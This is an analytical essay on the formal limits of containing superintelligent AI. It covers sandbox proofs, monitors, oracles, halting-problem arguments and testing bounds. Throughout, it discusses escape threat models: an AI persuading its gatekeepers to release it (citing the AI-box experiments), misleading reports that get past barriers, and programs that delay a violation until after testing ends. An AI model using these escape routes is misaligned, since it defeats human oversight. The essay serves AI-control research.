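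The hardware assumption can also fail. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superintelligence with present methods, point out that a correct proof based on a circuit diagram may show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, even though activity in neighbouring cells can change it on a real chip. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) explains that the proof remains valid after such a discovery, which undermines only the empirical claim that the real machine is secure.

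Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained on its own website that its proofs do not guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. Still, the proof means that an evaluator does not have to search 7,500 lines of code for faults, which is a large benefit if the evaluator then examines what the proof does not cover.

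Moon and Varshney claim that a more capable AI gains no advantage against such a barrier, which is true if all the assumptions hold. But if one of them is false, the danger depends on whether anyone finds the flaw, and a more capable AI is more likely to find it. Much of the evidence for the assumptions is that people have looked for faults and found none. That evidence is weaker when the AI behind the barrier can search better than they can.

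### The people who read the answers

Even if every assumption holds, such a barrier does not control what the AI tells people. The document-sorting AI can still save a misleading report. Sistla and colleagues write that no formal guardrail can prevent purely semantic attacks, which break no data-flow rule, without sacrificing usefulness.

Chalmers's "leakproof" simulated world has the same difficulty. People have to observe an AI to get any use out of it, and observing it lets information out, so Chalmers called the ideal impossible, or at least pointless. The same people decide whether to give the AI more access to the world, so what they observe can influence that decision.

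Chalmers added that a leakproof world would have to keep information from getting in. An AI with information about human psychology could predict how its observers would respond to what they saw. Its designers could withhold human texts and avoid talking to it, but it might still infer something about them from the design of its world. He concluded that people almost certainly cannot confine a superintelligence that tries to leave, though he still recommended simulated worlds for early systems.

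The first part of Chalmers's argument is very hard to dispute, because an AI can't benefit people without affecting them. But the argument refutes only the claim that a useful AI can have no effects at all. It doesn't refute a theorem such as "this system never sends a message", which forbids one kind of effect and allows others.

His conclusion about superintelligence also requires that at least one output the channel allows would lead people to release the AI, and that the AI can find it. This is more plausible when the channel allows more outputs. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow at most 2²⁰ possible outputs, about a million, while a page of 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 30 symbols allows 30²⁰⁰⁰. It is much easier to believe that some page of text would persuade a given person than that some string of twenty answers would. But even a narrow channel doesn't limit the harm a single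 wrong answer can do. Doctors might ask whether a new drug is safe and give it to a million patients because the AI answers yes.

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines Oracle AI, which does not act in the world except by answering questions. Controlling superintelligence in general had proved considerably harder than expected, which is a reason to try a narrower problem. People carry out any action based on an oracle's advice, so they have a chance to examine the advice first. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judge that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

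An oracle has a very narrow interface in the sense of Moon and Varshney's theorem, because it can only answer questions. This makes the boundary easy to verify and leaves most of the remaining risk in the content of the answers. An oracle is therefore safest for questions whose answers people can check without trusting it, such as requests for a formal proof. If it recommends an economic policy, people may act on the advice years before they can tell whether it was good. Chalmers thought that AI limited to answering questions could be a useful first step, but he expected people to build autonomous systems eventually.

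### What security costs in usefulness

An oracle only answers questions, so its user has to act on the answers. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) observes that giving an AI agent more authority makes it both more useful and riskier. Moon and Varshney's method does not remove this trade-off, because the strength of its guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is. It does let the designer of a framework choose a balance between usefulness and risk, and know exactly which actions that choice rules out.

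One drawback of a barrier is that it can stop harmless work. The monitor built by Sistla and colleagues blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one set of programming tasks and 5.0% on another. It cannot track exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads a confidential file and later writes a new one, the monitor treats the new file as confidential too, even if the script copied nothing into it.

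The assumptions behind a proof can also restrict what users do with a system, which Murray and van Oorschot count as a side effect of verification. For example, the seL4 proofs assume that devices with direct access to memory are either absent or behave correctly. Anyone who wants to connect such a device and keep the guarantee must first verify its driver.

A monitor that can only approve or refuse actions must either stop some legitimate work or let some harmful effects through. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can also hold an action back until a human operator, another program or another AI model decides. This decider can release only actions that the monitor has held back and cannot overturn a refusal, which limits the damage from bad decisions. If the decider refuses everything, the system is as strict as an ordinary monitor. Each action it releases makes the system more useful,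 but the safety of that action then depends on the decider's judgement. The decider also has to look at untrusted material, so the problem of people reading an AI's output returns on a smaller scale.

Ciliberto and colleagues try to make the AI useful without relying on case-by-case approval. In their system, the AI must supply a proof that each action it requests complies with an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The researchers prove that the contract's limits hold for every agent, including a hostile one, under assumptions that are not about the agent, and they have formalized the work in Lean. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does.

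One of their examples is a family that hires an AI agent to book a trip for at most €2,000. A fixed rule, such as a ban on payments above €500, would block a €900 hotel booking but allow five payments of €500, which exceed the budget. Under the contract, an agent that has already committed €900 may make any further booking if it proves that the new total, including fees, is at most €2,000. It can therefore spend up to €1,100 more, in whatever amounts and order suit the trip. If the agent cannot find a proof, the family misses that booking but stays within its budget. A more capable AI could find more proofs and get more done within the same limits.

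This works well for budgets, since a budget is a number. The family also wants a decent hotel, and no formula defines one. In Ciliberto and colleagues' approach, the two parties appoint a judge in advance, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its ratings as correct. The agent then has to prove that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7 out of 10. If the judge gives a bad hotel an 8, the agent can book it with a valid proof.

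## Does the halting problem make containment impossible?

Engineers prove software secure one program at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues use mathematics from the 1930s to argue that no general method can do this for superintelligence. *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about their paper, said control would be "fundamentally impossible", but the theorem in the paper is much narrower.

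### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it finishes running. Some programs never do, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, a few lines of code can search all positive whole numbers for a solution to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop when they find one. This program runs forever, but proving that meant proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Running the program would not have settled the question, because a program that is still going after a trillion steps may stop at the next one.

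The halting problem is to write one program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. Suppose there were one, called Halt. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Halt to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halt outputs yes and stops if Halt outputs no. If we run Contrary on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halt outputs about it, so Halt is wrong in both cases.

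Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly for every case. Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is always decidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

A more intelligent checker would not help, because Turing's proof assumes nothing about how Halt works. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that under known physics, no machine can compute anything that Turing's idealized computer cannot. Even an imaginary device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would fail on programs that could consult it, according to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026).

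In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Printing the letter X is one example. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, hides whatever T prints, and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when T halts on I, so a method that could always tell whether a program prints X would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

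Nobody seriously disputes these theorems. For readers who doubt the argument from a self-contradicting program, *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives both results from a theorem about polynomial equations, and a computer has checked the proofs.

### The proof that harm is undecidable

Alfonseca and colleagues replace the letter X with harm. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. For the sake of argument, they grant that somebody has defined harm precisely. They then describe three functions:

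```
Harm(R, D):       if running R on D would harm humans, return TRUE
                  otherwise, return FALSE

Control(R, D):    if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, prevent R from running on D
                  otherwise, let R run on D

HaltHarm(T, I):   run T on I
                  run HarmHumans()
```

Harm checks whether a program R would hurt people. It must not hurt anyone while it works, so it can't simply run R uncontained to see what happens. Control acts on Harm's result. HaltHarm is a test case for Harm, and HarmHumans stands for any routine that hurts people and finishes in a finite time. T runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody.

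The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Ask it about the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I).
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches its second line and harms people, so Harm returns TRUE.
4. If T runs forever on I, HaltHarm never reaches its second line, so Harm returns FALSE.
5. Harm therefore reveals, for every T and I, whether T halts on I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

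This proof is correct, but it concerns all programs. To connect it with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language includes the operation HarmHumans. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

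### Does the conclusion follow?

HaltHarm is two lines long and has no intelligence, so the proof applies equally to all software. According to the LessWrong post *Design, Implement and Verify*, this kind of argument "proves too much". The post describes a program that takes two numbers, a and b, and runs another program, T, for a steps. If T has halted by then, the first program returns a + b − 1, and otherwise it returns a + b. It always adds correctly only if T never halts, so no checker can tell, for every program, whether it adds two numbers. People can still make working calculators because they only need one program that adds correctly.

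Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence is justified for superintelligence. They may well be right, but undecidability doesn't justify treating the two cases differently, because it applies to phone apps too.

The added assumption is also too weak, because being *able* to simulate any program doesn't make an AI's harmfulness undecidable. The same proof does show that, for an AI that actually runs whatever program it finds in its input and then harms people, the question of which inputs lead to harm is undecidable. But the assumption is only that a superintelligence has the ability. A computer with no network hardware can simulate any program its user types in, yet it will never send a network message, whatever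 the input, so the question of whether it will send one is decidable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* similarly claims that any sufficiently expressive AI will display undecidable behaviour, and the same computer is a counterexample if "behaviour" includes what it sends.

The proof also treats containment as a matter of prediction, since Control has to decide before R starts. A guard program could instead let HaltHarm run and block the call to HarmHumans if it comes. This would contain even the proof's own test case without predicting whether T halts, because no harm occurs if T runs forever, and the guard blocks the call if T halts. A barrier that ignores every request to send a message works in the same way. Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, because all programs behind the barrier have the property of sending no messages.

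This guard's task is easy because HarmHumans is a labelled routine. Real harm is harder to detect because it has no label, and a misleading report looks much like an honest one. This is a serious problem for any barrier, but it comes from what people don't know about the world and would remain even if every program halted.

Fox objects instead that Rice's theorem covers only the relation between inputs and outputs, whereas containment may also depend on what a machine does in between. A machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Fox therefore considers it an open question whether containment is undecidable. On the simplest reading of Fox's definition, though, a variant of HaltHarm shows that it is undecidable. The program runs T on I in a code that cannot spell the secret, and writes the secret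 in memory only if T halts. Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI in five experiments, persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three. Those experiments are evidence that human gatekeepers can be persuaded, but they don't bear on whether a question about programs is undecidable.

### One checker for all programs, or a proof about one

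The month after the paper came out, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable.

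The CSER researchers also reject the added assumption. They argue that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. They note that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle.

Even Yampolskiy notes in *On Controllability of AI* that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs".

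The Cambridge reply successfully defends research on verification, but it leaves open whether anyone can find a proof for an AI worth building. The developers of a large neural network produce one particular program, but they have not chosen it for being easy to reason about. The CSER researchers grant that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice and call this a great potential source of risk.

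Some harmless programs can't be proved harmless. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Under the theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and these may include truths about an AI's safety. Suppose a program works through all the consequences of such axioms and harms people if it ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but nobody can prove that from those axioms alone. This limits what can be proved about individual programs, but a designer can avoid the limit by not building programs like that.

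Alfonseca and colleagues use tiny programs called busy beavers to suggest how hard particular cases of the halting problem can be. A busy beaver writes the most symbols of any halting program with the same number of internal states. The five-state busy beaver halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a six-state program discovered in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. When they wrote, nobody knew for certain whether about 40 five-state programs would ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

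They infer that a superintelligence must be harder to judge than a busy beaver because it would have vastly more states. But the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a program is to judge. Busy beavers are by definition the most extreme programs of their size. The seL4 kernel has far more states than any of these machines, and its designers could prove things about it because they wrote it in an orderly way.

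### Checkers that refuse when in doubt

A checker can be useful for containment without being right about every program. Suppose it approves a program if it finds a proof of safety within an hour and refuses it otherwise. This checker always gives an answer, and if its rules of proof are sound, it never approves a program that violates the specification. It will refuse some harmless programs. Rice's theorem implies that no improvement can eliminate all such refusals, but the theorem doesn't imply that the checker will approve any harmful program.

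Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the containment paper, warns in the press release that people could not tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the AI. The one-hour limit solves this problem, as long as the AI stays off until the checker approves it.

Compilers have worked this way for decades. According to *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), type systems restrict how people write programs so that particular properties become decidable, which trades flexibility for reliability. For example, a compiler may reject a program that adds a number to a word, even if that line would never run.

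Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier can be sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (passing every safe system) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) all at once. A cautious verifier would therefore reject some safe systems. For a dangerous technology this seems the right tradeoff, because approving an unsafe AI may kill people, while rejecting a safe one deprives them of its benefits. Passing tests would not be enough for approval, since any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untried.

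### Would a checkable AI be too weak?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this approach. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they hold that a superintelligence needs powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a language that can express any program. Without these, they argue, it could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, and there would be little point in building it.

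The demand for an unrestricted language is the weakest part of this answer. Programmers wrote the seL4 operating system kernel in C, which can express any program that fits in memory, and still proved it correct, because the proof only had to cover that one program. Hard problems also don't require programs that might run forever. A climate simulation covers a set number of years in steps of a set length, so it always halts. Developers could guarantee that an AI halts by limiting each task to a thousand years of computing, and users would lose no results they could have waited for.

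Rich input is not fatal either, because a verifier can work with ranges, as in the water-tank example, instead of predicting each input.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger argument about the range of things a useful AI would do. A cautious checker would have to block an AI that advises a government during an epidemic, so their complaint about usefulness is justified for this kind of work. But the checker would block it for lack of a good model and a good specification, and solving the halting problem would provide neither. The loss of usefulness also depends on the task. It would be almost zero for an AI that produces only mathematical proofs, because its users want to check the proofs anyway.

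Pearson (2016), in *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible*, raised the possibility of making an AI behave properly from the start, which would not require predicting arbitrary programs. Alfonseca replied that he did not think it feasible to ensure that a superintelligent AI would never harm people. This is an opinion about engineering, and the theorem does not support it.

### AI that always halts

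In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025; preprint 2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can verify an arbitrary AI. They conclude that developers should instead build AI from a few components already proven to have the desired property, using a few ways of combining them that preserve it. For example, if two components each finish within a second, running one after the other takes at most two seconds. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

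They also propose a judge, a program that examines each input and output and approves or disapproves. If it disapproves, the system replaces the output with a harmless one that the judge accepts, such as a refusal to answer. Every output that leaves the system therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the AI computed.

This works only if the AI finishes, because the judge needs a completed answer to examine. A basic neural network always finishes because it carries out a fixed number of mathematical operations. A language model produces its text piece by piece, and developers already cap the number of pieces. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may have no such cap, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that eventually forces the whole system to stop.

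They write that once halting is decidable for an autonomous system, its other properties become decidable too. This needs a qualification, as the strange adding program shows. It always halts, because it runs T for only a steps, yet no checker can tell in every case whether it adds correctly. To make such questions decidable, developers also have to limit the length of the inputs. An input of L bits can take only 2^L forms, so in principle a checker could try them all:

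| Input length | Number of possible inputs | Time to check them at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 80 bits | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 1,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹ | more than 10²⁸⁴ years |

A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, or one longish sentence. Melo and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest limiting a system to something like 2⁸⁰ steps, which they call tractable, instead of the 2^1,000,000 possible states of a computer with one megabit of memory. But even 2⁸⁰ steps would take a million machines 38 years at a billion steps per second each.

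Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is technically decidable for them, but this makes little practical difference if the checker has to try every case. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A computer could in principle work out the best move in each, but none will ever get through them all. Computer scientists expect no fast method for checking even one fixed finite system in the worst case. A single proof covering finite systems of every size is impossible in general, which matters if an AI can change its own program or hardware.

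Some cases are easier than the worst case, though. In chess, a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, because every diagonal move keeps it on the same colour. That one-line proof covers all 10⁴⁴ positions without examining any of them, and verified software relies on proofs of this kind. The benefit Melo and colleagues get from forced halting is therefore fairly modest. It ensures that the judge always has something to examine, but it doesn't make exhaustive checking practical, and proofs like the bishop's don't need forced halting.

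They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and that being able to decide whether an AI is safe doesn't make it safe. A judge that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several.

### Safe, trusted and general

A cautious checker has to abstain from some questions, and a theorem from 2025 identifies questions on which it must do so even though people can answer them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define three properties:

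- An AI system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI*, an artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version, the AI system A always gives the same answer to the same question, and its task is to determine whether programs halt. They write a program that calls A to check whether the program itself halts. If A answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts. A safe system cannot answer yes, because the answer would be false, so the program halts. People who assume that A is safe can prove this by the same reasoning, but A can never answer yes. People can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI.

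Time limits don't remove the obstacle. For any number of steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it runs for longer than that. A safe, trusted system must answer "don't know" about this program unless the system itself runs for almost as long. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities and may be off by up to 25 percentage points.

The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of AGI, under which a system fails if it misses a single problem, even one built around its own answers. People would fail a similar test. If Alice never says anything false, she cannot assert the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence". The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Alice can say so, but this hardly shows that she lacks general intelligence. Likewise, a second AI could solve the problem that defeats the first. Panigrahy and Sharan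 correctly reply that upgrading the first AI only makes room for a new problem built around the upgraded system. They also think that an AI with general abilities might plausibly face questions about its own answers, but they acknowledge that a system with such gaps could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety, that a system never makes a false claim, matters just as much for containment. A system that meets it could still give correct instructions for building a weapon, while one that often makes mistakes could be harmless if confined. The theorem limits what a perfectly truthful AI can tell people, but has no direct bearing on whether they can confine it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that other definitions may be more useful in practice.

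### The order "Disobey!"

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) offers a proof inspired by Gödel that complete control is incompatible with safety. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and may take the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

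Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" Obeying would mean disobeying, so the AI fails to follow the order either way. He also argues that delegated control leaves the AI in charge, and that implicit and aligned control trade some control for some safety without guaranteeing either.

The paradox shows that no system can carry out every order anyone could phrase, but containment doesn't require a system to do so. If someone types "Disobey!" to an AI whose only permitted actions are reading and writing files in one folder, the AI may do nothing, return an error message, or write a file of nonsense, and still stay within its limits. Yampolskiy's claim about implicit and aligned control would have wider consequences if it were true, but the paradox doesn't establish it. He supports the claim with a sketch of control falling as autonomy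 rises, which illustrates the trade-off but doesn't prove that every design must make it.

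## Can tests and observation ever clear a system for good?

If an AI opens a network connection that its operators have forbidden, one log entry proves that it broke the rule. Because a log covers only the past, it cannot prove that the AI will always keep the rule. Reading the AI's code can help, since a proof about the code also covers the future, but such proofs do not exist for every safe program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, published in November 2026 by Tomás Pérez-Acle of the Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, examines what can be proved from logs and from code.

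### Which rules can evidence confirm?

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and test it in isolation with no time limit. It applies one of three rules. A prohibition forbids the program from ever performing a certain operation, such as opening a safe. A confidentiality rule requires a program that receives one of two secret memos to publish the same report whichever memo it received. A responsiveness rule requires the program to eventually answer every request.

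Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a fixed procedure can check in finite time. "This program opens the safe at step 4,012" is a certificate, because the gatekeeper can run the program for 4,012 steps and look. A formal proof is another. A certificate may be of any length, and there is no limit on the time it takes to find one. Pérez-Acle proves the following about what certificates can cover:

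| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for both memos | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

"No" means that any reliable system of certificates misses some cases, though it may still cover a great many. For example, a program with no instruction to open the safe is easy to clear.

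To confirm that a program violates the prohibition, the gatekeeper needs only the number of the step at which the program opens the safe. Compliance is harder to confirm. HaltHarm, for example, runs another program T and opens the safe if T halts, so it is safe exactly when T runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, the gatekeeper could run T while searching for a certificate for HaltHarm, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

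More surprisingly, some leaks can't be confirmed either. Suppose a program publishes a zero and stops if it receives the first memo. If it receives the second, it runs T and publishes a zero only if T halts. If T runs forever, one report contains a zero and the other is blank, so anyone who reads the report can tell which memo the program had. But nobody can confirm this by watching, because a zero that will never come looks the same as one that is late. Other leaks are easy to catch, such as when the two reports begin with different words.

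Observation can neither prove nor disprove that a program is responsive, meaning that it eventually answers every request. The program may leave the next request unanswered, however many it has answered so far, and it may still answer a request that has been waiting for a year.

Pérez-Acle also proves that, for rules that concern only a program's visible behaviour, certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if a finite record of what each program did is enough to show that it belongs, whatever it does later. A finite record can show that a program opened the safe, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule-writers to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts. This is sensible advice for audits, but it doesn't replace containment, because a program can publish its statement and then open the safe. A rule against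 opening the safe is still a "never" rule, however it is worded.

### A program that is safe if Goldbach was right

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. The program is only a few lines long and contains no tricks. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture when the paper appeared.

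No exception exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so this program will pass any practical test. Pérez-Acle ran it with limits from 10 steps to a million, and it passed every time. The longest run examined the even numbers up to 2,000,004. As a control, Pérez-Acle applied the same test to a program that opens the safe if it finds a square number of one million or more. The test detected the violation at step 1,001. The test therefore detects violations, but only those that happen before it ends.

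A proof can sometimes clear a program that no test could. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code, written with Claude, on 20 November. The next day the Lean community certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality holding for every positive whole number, so someone could have written a program that searches for an exception and opens the safe if it finds one. Before the proof, a gatekeeper could have run that program for years without learning whether it was safe, but now a gatekeeper could use the finite proof to clear it.

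Better mathematics will not clear every safe program, though. For any fixed system of certificates, or rulebook, a programmer can write a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would be false, because the program would find it and open the safe. A rulebook that is never wrong therefore contains none, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. The program is safe, but the rulebook cannot clear it. A larger rulebook would also fail to clear some safe program.

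These gaps can appear in short programs. Pérez-Acle built the troublesome program for each of four simple checkers, whose code was between 64 and 409 characters long. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a similar conclusion from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove that a particular case both complies with a policy and has complexity greater than n. If it could prove this for some enormous n, a short program could go through all the proofs, stop at the first such proof and print the case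 it is about. The program would need little more than a description of the proof system and the number n, which takes only 30 bits to write down even if n is a billion. The case's complexity would then be less than n, which contradicts the proof.

The proof is correct, but it does not imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. The system may be able to prove that a case is compliant even if it cannot prove how complex the case is. For example, if the policy is that an AI's output must be an even number, a checker can certify any compliant output from its last digit, however random the other digits are. The program that searches for its own certificate better supports the claim that every fixed proof system misses some safe cases.

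### What a time limit changes

Real systems often limit how long a program may run. If the limit is one hour, the gatekeeper can find out whether the program will open the safe in that time by running it in isolation for an hour. The gatekeeper can check all three rules this way if the responsiveness rule also covers only a fixed number of requests.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can read the code of any program and always give the right answer within a second. The proof uses a program that, like Contrary in Turing's proof, runs the gatekeeper on its own text and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. If the verdict arrives with enough of the hour left for the program to do the opposite, the verdict is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore spend as long on this program as the program is allowed to run, to within a constant factor.

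Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers with eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was right in all eight cases. The other seven were wrong in every case. They included one that ran the program for half the time, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

This theorem is only a limited problem for containment. In the worst case, an infallible check before the program runs takes about as much computation as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation, so operators can use the sandbox instead, provided it can recognize the operation. The theorem also applies only to checks that must classify every program correctly. A check that may answer "don't know" can be much faster.

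### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper may refuse some safe programs, as long as it admits the ones that its users need and none that break the rule. Let O be the programs it must admit, P all the programs that comply with the rule, and A the programs it actually admits. It does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set A between O and P is decidable. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough that certificates can cover A.

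Suppose a company only needs programs that store a number and then return it. The gatekeeper can recognize these programs by their two instructions, and none of them opens the safe, so the company gets everything it needs with no risk of admitting a program that does. Linux has a more useful gatekeeper of this kind. It lets small extensions called eBPF programs run inside its kernel, but its verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

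Whether such a list exists depends on what the users need. If they need every safe program, then O equals P and no such list exists. A crude list can also exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program of a very simple kind and listed only those with no instruction to open the safe. The list included 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better list would have excluded fewer, since programs this small can all be classified exactly. The theorem gives no estimate of how many safe programs a list would exclude among those an advanced AI might write.

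### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple imaginary computer to see how often a short test goes wrong. There were 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the safe was still shut.

Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and at every program length at least half of those had opened the safe by step 6. An 8-step test caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it wrongly passed 30.2% of those with 24. That share fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

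The figures may be slightly too favorable because Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true status the analysis could not determine, and hard cases are more likely to be among those.

Running the confidentiality test for longer did not eliminate all its errors. Beyond 64 steps, it still wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length, no matter how long it ran. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly failed 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless report for both memos but at different speeds, so one copy was longer than the other whenever the test stopped. These errors reduced usefulness somewhat but let no secrets out.

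Random programs rarely cause trouble after passing a test, because nothing in them is designed to wait. However, anyone can beat a 128-step test with a counter. One of Pérez-Acle's designs counts down from a chosen number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3, so starting at 63 delays the violation until step 129. The obstacle therefore depends on somebody writing programs to get past the gatekeeper. The random programs are somewhat encouraging about code from an AI with no wish to escape, although such code is not random either. But containment also has to work on an AI that would use the counter. Lengthening the test does not solve this problem, but a gatekeeper that demands a proof can refuse the program with the counter.

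### How much is a clean record worth?

Nobody has proved that today's large neural networks are safe, so developers rely heavily on tests. A clean record cannot show that a system will never fail, but it can support an upper limit on how often it fails.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p, we get

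p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With any higher failure rate, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound. After 300 escape attempts with no escape, for example, the bound is 1%.

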